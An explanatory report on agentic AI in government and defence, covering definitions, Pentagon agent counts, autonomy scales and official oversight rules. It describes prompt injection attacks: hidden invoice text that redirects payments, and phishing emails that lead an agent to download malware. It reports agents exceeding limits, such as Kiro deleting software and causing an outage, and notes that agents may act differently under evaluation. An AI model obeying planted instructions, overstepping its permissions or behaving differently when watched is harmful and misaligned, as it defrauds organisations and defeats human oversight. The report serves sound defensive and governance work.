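# Agentic AI workflows in government and defence: autonomy in data analysis, cybersecurity and decision support, and what it means for human oversight

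## What makes a workflow agentic

In an agentic workflow, one or more AI agents plan and carry out the steps of a task, while people set the goal and the limits. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions through other software, such as searching a database, updating a record or sending an email. The model is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Engineers were already writing programs they called agents in the 1990s, for jobs such as monitoring computer infrastructure, but those programs mostly followed rules that a programmer had written in advance. With a language model, a user can state the goal in ordinary words and leave the choice of steps to the software. Developers began connecting language models to outside tools on a large scale in late 2023, and the word "agentic" came into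 regular use in 2024.

Governments and armed forces have since adopted such systems to analyse data, handle casework, defend computer networks, and help commanders compare options. In each case, software takes steps that an official or officer used to take. The people in charge have to decide which of those steps to approve, which only to monitor, and which to leave entirely to the agent, so its autonomy is a matter of degree.

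### The parts and the cycle

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives a good inventory of an agent's parts. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance in May 2026 with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The central part is the model, which is supported by tools, outside sources of data, a memory and some means of planning. The agent also needs a goal and a set of permissions, meaning what it is technically able to read, change or send.

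A language model by itself only produces text. A developer gives it a tool by describing in words the tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. When the model produces a request in the right format, known as a tool call, ordinary software around the model carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer. Engineers describe this as a cycle of perceiving, reasoning and acting, which repeats until the agent reaches the goal, runs into a limit or has to wait for a person.

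Suppose a cleaning firm sends a government department an invoice for £4,920, covering twelve visits in October at £410 each, and a finance officer wants to check it against the contract and prepare the payment. With a chatbot, the officer would find the contract, paste both documents into the chat window and ask whether they match. The contract price is £395 a visit, so the chatbot would answer that the invoice is £180 too high. It might also suggest looking for a later amendment, but a person would have to do that.

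An agent starts earlier and continues for longer. It opens the invoice in the department's mailbox (perceiving), works out that it needs the contract (reasoning) and searches the contract register for the supplier's name (acting). The search result is the next thing it perceives. It finds the same £180 difference, but responds by searching again, and finds an amendment raising the price to £410 from 1 October. The agent then compares the twelve visits on the invoice with the building's entry log, which shows eleven, and emails the building manager about the missing one. The manager replies the next morning that the cleaners came on a Saturday, when nobody was keeping the log. The agent creates a payment of £4,920 in the finance system, attaches the amendment and the manager's reply, and leaves it for the officer to release.

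Nobody specified that sequence in advance. If the first search had returned the amended contract, the agent would have needed one fewer search. If the manager had denied the twelfth visit, the next step would have been a letter to the supplier. The agent needed memory to resume the case after waiting overnight. It had permission to read the mailbox, the register and the log, write to colleagues, and create a payment, but not to release one. The wait at the end is an approval point, where the agent cannot continue without a person's decision.

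A large department might split the job among several agents, with one reading invoices, another searching contracts and another checking the results. The orchestrator is the software or agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that some agents can also create sub-agents for particular pieces of work. The agencies warn that errors spread in such arrangements because each step takes the previous result as given. If the first search returned the contract of a different firm with a similar name, the payment could be wrong even if every later comparison was done correctly.

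### Prompt injection and least privilege

The model receives everything as text, including both the officer's instruction and the supplier's invoice, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts to obey. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. A fraudster could add a line to the invoice, in white letters on a white page, instructing any software that processes it to change the supplier's bank details to those of another account. The fraudster would need no password or direct access to the department's systems. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email whose hidden instructions cause an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and they note that an agent can also pick up planted text through a web search.

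The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises public servants to treat text from outside as data to analyse and never as instructions to follow. This is surely the right design aim, but instructing the model to do it is not enough, because the model that must keep data and instructions apart is the same one that confuses them. A cautious designer therefore assumes that some planted instructions will get through and limits their possible effects.

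This is the purpose of least privilege, an old principle of computer security that a program should have no more access than its task requires. An agent that checks invoices does not need to change bank details, and if it has no means of doing so, the white text fails even if it persuades the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

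An agent with excessive permissions can do damage even without an attacker. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes a case, which the Financial Times first reported, involving Kiro, an agent at Amazon Web Services. Kiro reportedly tried to upgrade a piece of software by deleting it and starting again, which it could do without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage.

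The Government of Canada recommends that agents start with permission only to read and draft, and that departments add permission to send, update or publish only for the steps that need it. It also recommends giving each agent a plain label such as "draft only", but a label does not itself limit what an agent can do. In an illustrative case from its guide, a service agent meant only to draft replies starts closing clients' cases, because certain reply actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a case as resolved. Strict least privilege therefore depends on what every connected system will do with the agent's output, which is harder to establish than what the agent's designers intended.

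Least privilege restricts what an agent can do directly, but it has much less effect on what the agent can lead a person to do. An agent with the narrowest useful permissions can still follow planted instructions to write "amendment checked" in the note to the finance officer, and an officer who trusts the note will release the money.

### What the official definitions have in common

The Australian government's definition, written for its own public service, has the same core as those of the six cyber agencies and Canada. All three describe systems that take in information from their surroundings, pursue a goal, choose actions and carry them out through tools, over more than one step and without a person directing each. Canada puts this most briefly, saying that agentic AI is "defined more by what the system does (acts)" than by the content it produces.

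The definitions differ on how much the person giving the goal must specify. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives" as one mark of an agentic system. Australia's civilian definition refers instead to "predefined objectives", and the Government of Canada tells departments to consider agentic AI only when they have clearly defined the outcomes they intend. These descriptions partly overlap, because a goal like the finance officer's can specify the result but not how to reach it. The remaining difference in emphasis probably comes from the bodies' different jobs. The cyber agencies are describing a technology and its hazards, whatever form it takes, while the other two are describing what they are prepared to let public servants use.

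Under the Australian civilian definition, an agent acts "within assigned permissions and constraints". Read literally, this means an agent stops being one when it gets round its restrictions, which would make the definition unsuitable for the auditors and investigators who may have to apply it. The six agencies avoid this problem by counting privileges among an agent's attributes without specifying whether they are well chosen, so a system that is dangerous because it has too much access still counts as an agent.

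Other differences matter less. The cyber agencies require an AI model and write mainly about language models, while Australia also allows for older kinds of machine learning and Canada does not specify the technology. Only Australia requires an agent to keep some internal record of its progress, although the six agencies list memory among the usual components. Canada's guide is inconsistent on one point. It illustrates "increasingly agentic AI" with a series of meeting schedulers, the lowest of which only suggests times, while a person chooses one and sends the invitations. By Canada's own test, that software produces content but does not act. The example is reasonable as the bottom of a scale, but a department that counted it as an agent would also have to count most calendar software.

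### Neighbouring systems and hard cases

Finance departments automated invoice checks long before language models existed. A script compares the invoice total with the purchase order, passes the invoice if they match and sends it to a clerk if they don't. A programmer fixed both branches in advance, so an unexpected price always goes to the clerk. Statistical scoring uses a model trained on past cases, which can, for example, give each benefit applicant a fraud risk score. The score can seriously harm an applicant, but the model does not work towards a goal or take any further step. A rule or an official determines what happens to someone with a high score.

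Autonomous weapons are a separate category, defined by their use of force. Once someone activates them, they select and strike targets without a further human decision. An engineer could build one from sensors and fixed rules, without a language model or planning. An agent that collects reports and drafts options for a commander is decision support, not a weapon. Decision support is software that finds, ranks or drafts options for a person who formally makes the decision.

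In practice, these systems are combined. An agent can use a script or a fraud score as a tool, and a scripted process can pass a single difficult step to an agent. It helps to classify each part by whether a programmer chose the next step in advance, a person chooses it at the time, or the model chooses it.

A tool called an "agent" is not necessarily agentic. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its staff can use commercial AI models. In March 2026 it added Agent Designer, a Google tool with which users make "agents" by describing what they want in plain language. A GenAI.mil user writing in DefenseScoop judged the tool to be largely a customisable chatbot builder. The user enters instructions, uploads reference documents and then opens a chat. The result is a saved prompt whose answers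 fit the job better than a general chatbot's would. It does nothing between messages, so it is not an agent under the core meaning shared by the three official definitions.

The same writer had set up an "agent" to produce a brief on personnel recovery news every morning, but thought it fell short of a true agent because it could not email the brief to the team, or even to the writer. Delivery seems the wrong test, since a simple script can email a file every day. The test should be how the software produces the brief. If it runs one stored query each morning and the model summarises the results, it is a scheduled search with a summary added. A model that picks its own queries, reads the results and searches again where something is missing is an agent, even if it can only read. The Government of Canada presumably also counts read-only systems as agents, since "read only" is one of its suggested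 permission levels for them.

An image detector that draws boxes around vehicles in drone footage is not an agent, even if a great deal depends on its output. It perceives and, in a limited sense, classifies, but it has no goal beyond the current image and chooses no action. It can still be part of an agentic workflow if an agent uses its output to decide which area to examine next. The detector is then one of the agent's tools, though its own code has not changed.

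### How many agents the Pentagon has

GenAI.mil is the largest example with public figures, though those figures need some care. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors are permitted to use the portal. Its models handle unclassified work, some of it sensitive. The portal is mostly office software, separate from tools built for commanders, such as Agent Network, which is covered in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026).

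DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said one and a half million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 in December. That was almost certainly the number who had ever used the GenAI.mil platform. Two weeks later the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2026), said 1.6 million people "have used" it. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said 1.7 million people had used it and about half a million seemed to do so nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported an official's count for one week that was higher than Mazol's total since the launch. Either Mazol's number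 was out of date or the two officials were counting different things. *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a page sponsored by the supplier, Google Public Sector, calls the 1.7 million "daily users", which is a reason to be wary of suppliers' numbers.

The often-quoted total of more than half a million custom agents also comes from a Google-sponsored page, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. The War Department's own release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 2026), gives only "hundreds of thousands", a phrase the CDAO repeated in June. The last exact official count seems to be just over 103,000 agents, which a Pentagon official gave Breaking Defense in mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool became available. Later that month, a named official, Jacob Glassman, gave a round figure of 100,000 in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon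 uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Half a million by the autumn is compatible with these figures, but only the Google-sponsored page supports it.

According to the April figures, staff had run 1.1 million sessions, each being one use of one agent by one person. That was about eleven sessions per agent since the launch, and the current rate of 180,000 a week was fewer than two per agent. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, so the typical agent must have had far fewer than the average, and many were presumably experiments that their makers tried once or twice and abandoned.

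None of these counts separates agents that can act from those that can only write. Nearly all the examples that officials and Google have publicised involve writing. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), Google's post introducing the tool, mentions drafting award submissions and breaking a project down into a checklist. The War Department's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes agents that "perform multi-step tasks", but the tasks are after-action reports, memos based on images and the analysis of financial data. The official told Breaking Defense that some of the most popular agents draft standard staff papers, which a person is supposed to review before submitting them. ChatGPT joined the portal in August with chat, files, projects and customised chatbots, and other features were to follow, Vincent reported. Early in 2026 a critic complained in DefenseScoop that the portal had no programming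 interface, so nobody could connect it to mission planning software or logistics trackers. All this suggests that most of the Pentagon's "agents" are saved prompts, some of them very useful, and that only a small, unpublished fraction are agents in the strict sense.

It could change quickly. Google Cloud's *Agent Designer* documents a commercial product in which users can connect agents to email, file storage and project software, give them sub-agents and run them on a schedule. What such an agent can do depends on the connections and permissions that an administrator has provided, according to Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview*, which describes a related product. If the Pentagon's version works in the same way, whether an agent only drafts text or also acts depends largely on an administrator's settings. A new connection to email or a finance system could let agents that staff built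 as drafting aids send messages and change records, without their makers rewriting them. Harper reports that in September the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents, while Mazol announced that it would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top secret networks.

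## Degrees of autonomy and the place of the human

People use "autonomy" for at least three things: what an agent could do without help, what its permissions allow, and how much people let it do in practice. When an administrator connects a GenAI.mil agent to email, for example, the agent's permissions expand. The model is no more capable than before, and the user may watch it just as closely, but people would still say the agent had become more autonomous.

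### Capability, permissions and practice

The best-known figures are for capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In 2023 the figure was about four minutes. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), which argues for placing agents under military commanders, reports that by August 2026 it had passed 16 hours, the longest METR can measure reliably. Most of the Pentagon's "agents" appear to be models this capable behind a plain chat window, with hardly any permissions and no freedom to act.

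*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously and unsupervised in the background of an application. It needs little capability and can affect almost nothing, yet in practice it has complete freedom. By contrast, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a paper on public-sector systems, describes an agent that can update an official database or send a formal notice, but only when an official triggers each step. This agent has high permissions but little freedom, and a mediocre model might be good enough because the official does the planning.

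An agent's autonomy in practice is the hardest to establish, because its settings don't show it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if an agent is supposed to wait for a person's approval but that approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy states. The paper suggests checking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

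Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability and tools. Safin and Balta accept the distinction but argue that a designer cannot set each one freely. The less often people correct an agent, the more reliable it has to be unaided, so its scope has to be limited to what the model can handle. This seems right for anyone building a system, but the separation still matters for describing or auditing one. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a single click of approval to do so. A test of unaided capability would rate the second as safer, although the risks are much the same if the user always approves.

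### Three scales and one task

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Later writers usually describe its ten levels as follows. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

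Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken these levels more seriously than expected. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four functions, which are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Each function has its own level of automation, so a system can gather all the information automatically and leave the whole decision to a person.

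Feng and colleagues grade the user's role instead. An operator (level 1) plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (2) shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant (3) gives advice while the agent leads. An approver (4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs sign-off, and an observer (5) can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch but has no other control. These names are easy to confuse with those on an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. That scale uses similar names for the AI's role, so its "consultant" is an AI at level 2, which contributes only when a person calls on it.

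Suppose a national cyber security centre uses an agent to sort threat reports from companies and partner agencies. For each report, the agent searches past incidents, estimates how serious the threat is, and puts the report in an urgent or a routine queue. It can also close reports that look like duplicates or false alarms. A duty analyst can move any report between queues and reopen closed ones. The centre is considering three rules for closing a report.

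| Rule for closing a report | Sheridan and Verplank | Parasuraman and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst must approve | Level 5 | Decision medium, the other functions high | Approver (4) |
| The agent waits an hour for an objection, then closes it | Level 6 | Decision fairly high, the other functions high | Between approver and observer |
| The agent closes it at once and records this in a log | Level 8 | All functions high | Nearest to observer (5) |

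The ten levels separate the three rules most sharply, but only for closing reports. Under every rule the agent queues reports without asking, which is level 7 or 8, so a centre that described its agent as "level 5" would leave out most of what it does. The scale also has no natural place for searching and rating, although these determine which reports look like false alarms. The grades for gathering and analysis cover these steps, and show that the analyst who approves a closure relies on evidence the agent chose and weighed. If the analyst picked the past incidents for comparison, the grade for gathering would fall and nothing else in the table would change.

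Feng's roles cause a different difficulty, since the same analyst fits two levels. The analyst can move and reopen reports at will, like a collaborator (level 2), but hears from the agent only when a closure needs sign-off, like an approver (level 4). Under the last rule the analyst is not strictly an observer either, since Feng's observer can only switch the agent off. Safin and Balta, who adapted the scale for public bodies, let their observer intervene. Two departments could therefore both report an agent at level 5, even though one can correct it and the other can only shut it down.

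For sorting threat reports, the separate grades for gathering, analysis, decision and action are the most informative, and the ten levels can be used to grade the decision more finely. Feng's roles are better for telling staff what their job will be.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of oversight often use coarser terms. A human is *in the loop* for a step if the agent cannot take it until a person approves. A human is *on the loop* if the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The human is *out of the loop* if nobody approves the step and nobody is in a position to stop it in time. The one-hour wait puts the analyst on the loop at eleven in the morning. At three in the morning, when nobody is at the desk, the same software runs with the human out of the loop, even if someone reads the log later.

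Human involvement in commercial agents can differ between design and operation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 deployed agents. Six are business products in which people set the triggers, actions and limits in advance. An event such as a new email can then start the agent, which works without human involvement. In five of the 30, users cannot easily steer the agent between sending a request and receiving the result.

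Now suppose that the centre's agent takes forty steps over one serious report. It makes 26 searches, eight comparisons and four updates to internal records, then drafts and sends a warning to the affected company and asks a network operator to block a web address. A person approves the last two steps. The centre can accurately call this "human in the loop", since the agent sends nothing outside the centre without approval, while a critic can accurately say that people approve 5% of the steps. The label and the percentage would both still be accurate if the person approved the first two searches instead, but the agent would then be warning companies without approval. Even when a person approves the last two steps, a mistaken identification at step nine could lead them to approve a warning to the wrong company.

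Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe such a workflow as a graph of agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, rather than giving it a single label. Work pauses at each checkpoint for permission or other input, so a reader can see what each approval covers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts human interventions. Its main measure, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* interventions per task. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 60 with no intervention and another 25 with one or two, its TCR@0 is 60% and its TCR@2 is 85%. This improves on a label because it shows how often the work needs a person. But it assumes that the person would approve every action referred to them, so it doesn't measure how well they scrutinise those actions.

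Evidence also suggests that adding approvals does not eliminate any type of failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 incidents involving deployed agents into 12 types of failure, and every type occurred at both of the autonomy levels it compared. The level affected the form of a failure, how far it spread and whether anyone could undo it. Incident collections leave out runs in which nothing went wrong, so these findings cannot show that failures are equally common at both levels, but they do count against treating low autonomy as sufficient protection.

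### How much freedom people give agents

The most detailed measurements of practice are in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which the AI company Anthropic published in February 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and see how users changed with experience. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the interface through which other companies build on Anthropic's models, but could not link these calls into sessions. For privacy reasons, they did not read the underlying records. Anthropic's model Claude classified them instead, for example by scoring each sampled tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy.

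At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they switched on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

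Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary, or, in the terms above, from in the loop to on the loop. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the numbers. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, so switching the prompts off would raise interruptions even if users paid no more attention. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks. The two curves are each plotted against experience, so they do not show how often people interrupt the sessions they have put on automatic approval.

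Most stretches of unsupervised work were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This inference rests on a loose comparison with METR's figure, as the company partly concedes. METR's figure is the time a human would need for a task that the model completes half the time, while Anthropic measured how long the model ran. It may be reasonable to limit the autonomy of an agent that fails half its hardest tasks.

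Among tool calls from other companies' software, 87% of those for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and the example given is an email to a customer. Safin and Balta class automatic email in a public body as reversible because the recipient can catch a mistake, so the share of irreversible actions depends a good deal on who classifies them.

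A separate survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), found that 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. This is close to Anthropic's 40% only by coincidence, because Anthropic's figure is a share of sessions, not people. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something, and figures for automatic approval would not include such cases.

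There are good reasons to doubt that these findings apply to government. Claude Code's users are overwhelmingly writing software, which they can test, compare and correct before release. An official checking an agent's summary of a benefit claim may have to read the whole file, and an error the official misses can harm the claimant. Anthropic expects that the effort of checking could slow the growth of trust in fields such as law and medicine. It could also speed that growth if busy officials approve what they have no time to verify. The experienced users are also unusually heavy users. They all signed up after 19 September 2025, so they had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time of publication. And in a department, an administrator may fix the approval points, leaving the official unable to change them.

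Anthropic, which sells the agents, nevertheless advises policymakers that requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That may well be true of long coding jobs, but programmers' habits are weak evidence that it also holds for casework or targeting.

The February figures are also dated. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that from 14 August Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans. In this mode, software screens the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made the change after a test in which most paid testers approved a planted dangerous command. Whatever its merits, the change gave many users' agents more freedom without those users choosing it. A department that buys an agent should find out whether its supplier can also change the agent's autonomy without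 the department's consent.

### Graduated autonomy

Public bodies can also loosen control on purpose. Safin and Balta describe an organisation whose agent reads incoming documents, identifies the responsible unit and emails each item there with a summary. In one configuration, an expert had to approve every dispatch. As accuracy improved, the designers removed that step and kept the expert in the loop only as a fallback, for items on which the software's confidence is low. An item that the software misclassifies with high confidence now goes out without an expert's approval.

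Graduated autonomy means giving an agent more freedom after it has performed well with less. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it, along with continuous evaluation to determine when to extend or reduce an agent's autonomy. The case for it is strong because early mistakes happen while people are still checking the agent's work and its permissions are narrow. Staff also learn where the agent is weak, and the evidence comes from the organisation's own work, which makes it more useful than a supplier's demonstration. Managers don't have to choose between approving every action indefinitely and trusting a new system from the first day.

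Feng and colleagues propose a more formal test. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a required success rate, a person helps in the next round by approving or rejecting its actions. If it still falls short, the person gives advice in the following round, and the help increases until the agent passes. Its level of autonomy depends on the least help it needs to pass. An outside body could then certify the agent up to that level, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's model, tools or environment changed.

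A good record consists mostly of easy cases, so it can hide failures on serious ones. Suppose the cyber centre's agent has sorted 10,000 reports, five of them about serious intrusions, and got 99.9% right. Its ten errors could include all five serious reports. Even five correct out of five would prove little, because an agent that misses 45% of serious intrusions has about a one in twenty chance of catching five in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). That chance is just too high to rule out such an agent with the usual 95% confidence.

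Difficulty for people also does not predict difficulty for a model. Nichols reports from METR's results that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols takes this as a reason to qualify agents task by task, as armed forces do with people. It is a good reason to do so, and an equally good reason not to give an agent more autonomy in one task because it succeeded at another.

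Attackers make the problem worse because attacks are not a random sample of the agent's work. The agent's performance on ten thousand honest reports does not show how it would treat one containing planted instructions. The six agencies add that agents may behave differently when under evaluation, which would make a trial period a poor guide to their later behaviour.

The centre can partly remedy this by keeping a separate record for serious cases and adding realistic invented ones, including attacks, until there are enough to count. About 60 cases without a miss would show, at the same level of confidence, that the agent misses fewer than one in twenty. But invented cases cover only what their writers thought of, so some limits should not depend on the record at all. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and preventing an agent approved for such work from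 moving into riskier work by itself. Within those limits, graduated autonomy suits frequent tasks whose results someone can check quickly and reverse easily. The centre could reasonably let its agent close duplicate reports without approval once its record is good enough. Even after 10,000 good decisions about spam, however, the agent should still need an analyst's approval to close a report of a suspected attack on a power station.

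## What official rules mean by human oversight

Official texts use "human oversight" to mean six duties, often without separating them. People should understand what the system can do and why it produced a result, monitor it while it works, approve certain steps in advance, intervene to correct or overrule it, stop it, and be able to reverse its effects. Requiring an analyst's approval before an agent closes a report about a power station is an example of the third duty.

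A rule can impose some of these duties and omit others. Someone who can stop an agent may be unable to recall the letters it has already sent, and an official may approve every payment without knowing that the agent searches only one of two registers. The duties also fall on different people. Only a developer or an administrator can build a stop control or a reliable log, while whoever is on shift monitors the agent and approves its actions.

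### Six texts and their force

Two of the main texts are advice: the May 2026 joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies, and the Government of Canada's guide for public servants. A third is harder to classify because some of its statements use the word "must" and others use "should". Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the civilian public service, added these statements on agents to its existing AI standard in June 2026.

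The other three are binding, but they were written for AI or weapons in general, not for agents. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is law. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, binds US federal agencies. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the Pentagon and the US armed forces.

| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Digital Transformation Agency | Government of Canada | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US memorandum M-25-21 | Department of Defense, 3000.09 |
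|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | Advises records of reasoning and sources | Must explain how the system decides | Advises planning for explanation | Overseers must be able to grasp limits and interpret output | Must train operators | Interface must be clear to trained operators |
| Monitor | Advises, including internal steps | Must | Advises | Must be possible | Must | System must report its status |
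| Approve | Advises for high-impact actions | Must have a person in or on the loop | Advises for most actions that change a system | Only for remote biometric identification | No fixed steps | Senior officials approve some weapons, not each use |
| Intervene | Advises live interruption | Must | Advises | Must be able to override | Must | Must allow "appropriate" judgment |
| Stop | Advises safe defaults | Lists kill switches as best practice | Advises an external kill switch | Must have a stop control | Must have a fail-safe where practicable | Must have a way to deactivate functions |
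| Reverse | Advises rollback | Lists rollback as best practice | Advises undo where feasible | Output only | Appeals for people affected | No general duty |
| Binding force | None | "Must" within best-practice guidance | None by itself | Law | Binding, with waivers | Binding within the Pentagon |
| Defence | Yes | Civilian agencies | Federal departments generally | Excludes purely military use | Excludes national security systems | Weapons only |

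### What the advisory texts recommend

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that an agent should have a person's approval before taking any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records. An agent's request to delete a log should stay in quarantine until a person has reviewed it. The agencies also say that the designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, the agent could misjudge a risk, or a planted instruction could stop it from asking for approval.

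The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they want both agreement among the agents and a person's approval. Agents built on the same model are likely to miss the same problems, so for moderate-stakes actions, three approvals from such agents could be little safer than one.

The advice on approval fits poorly with the agencies' recommendation to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If organisations followed that recommendation strictly, few high-impact actions would come up for approval. The agencies probably mean that even a low-risk task can include a dangerous step, as when an agent tidying old files is about to delete the only copy of one. The restriction is still hard to reconcile with their opening remark that agents increasingly support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence and critical infrastructure.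 Taken literally, the restriction would rule out many military uses of agents, although the US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, is part of the Pentagon.

The Government of Canada sets a lower threshold for involving a person. Its guide recommends a review step whenever an agent's action changes the state of a system, for example by sending, publishing, approving, spending or updating a record. It makes an exception for actions that have a demonstrably low impact and that staff can easily reverse. Correcting an address in a pension record would have a moderate impact, because a mistake could send the next payment letter to the wrong house. Under the Canadian guide a person should review that change, while under the cyber agencies' guidance a second agent might be enough.

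The Canadian guide bases its advice on two principles. "Bounded autonomy" means tight, explicit limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions. "Recoverability" means that staff can pause or stop the agent and quickly return it to a safe state. Recoverability requires a kill switch outside the agent and a log that the agent cannot alter. When an action cannot be fully undone, the guide recommends previews, approvals, a way to withdraw or correct the result, and a legal review of whether an agent is suitable for the job.

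Much of the rest of the guide concerns people. It says that each agent should have a named owner, and that departments should pause or reassign an official's agents when that official leaves. Departments should also plan how much oversight an agent will need and who will pay for it, and allow for fatigue among people who approve things all day. The guide warns of "automation drift", in which a team gradually starts treating an agent's rankings or summaries as decisions. One suggested remedy is for experts to do some of the agent's tasks by hand from time to time and compare the results. A poor match could mean that the agent needs adjusting or that the staff have lost the skill.

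### Australia's "must" and "should"

In its addendum, the Digital Transformation Agency says agencies "must" do three things: assign a human who is accountable for what AI agents decide, maintain human oversight and intervene when necessary, and explain how the system reaches decisions. It says they "should" set up an orchestrator and manage what agents remember.

The mandatory part requires agencies to keep a person either in the loop or on the loop, so an agency can comply without anyone approving anything in advance. The addendum lists human review at key stages and a way for people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions, but it doesn't make clear whether each item is compulsory or an example of how to comply. The lists for accountability and explanation are examples, because they begin with "This may include".

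The rules also make some duties mandatory while only recommending the means of performing them. Accountability for an agent's decision depends on a record of how the agents reached it. Yet the rules say only that agencies "should" capture the prompts that agents write, and the agents' inputs and outputs throughout the workflow. An agency that kept no such record could still name an accountable official, but that official would have little to consult when something went wrong.

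The Digital Transformation Agency's overview of the addendum describes the whole document as best-practice guidance, and introduces human oversight with "should" where the detailed criterion uses "must". It is arguable which wording prevails. The overview also covers approvals, bounded planning, continuous monitoring, kill switches and rollback, so the Australian text deals with all six duties. However, its firmest language concerns having an accountable person and some form of oversight, much more than what that person must be able to do. Australia's wider policy on AI in government exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies.

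### European law and the American memoranda

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications. The developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. The design must help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Under Article 26, the body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

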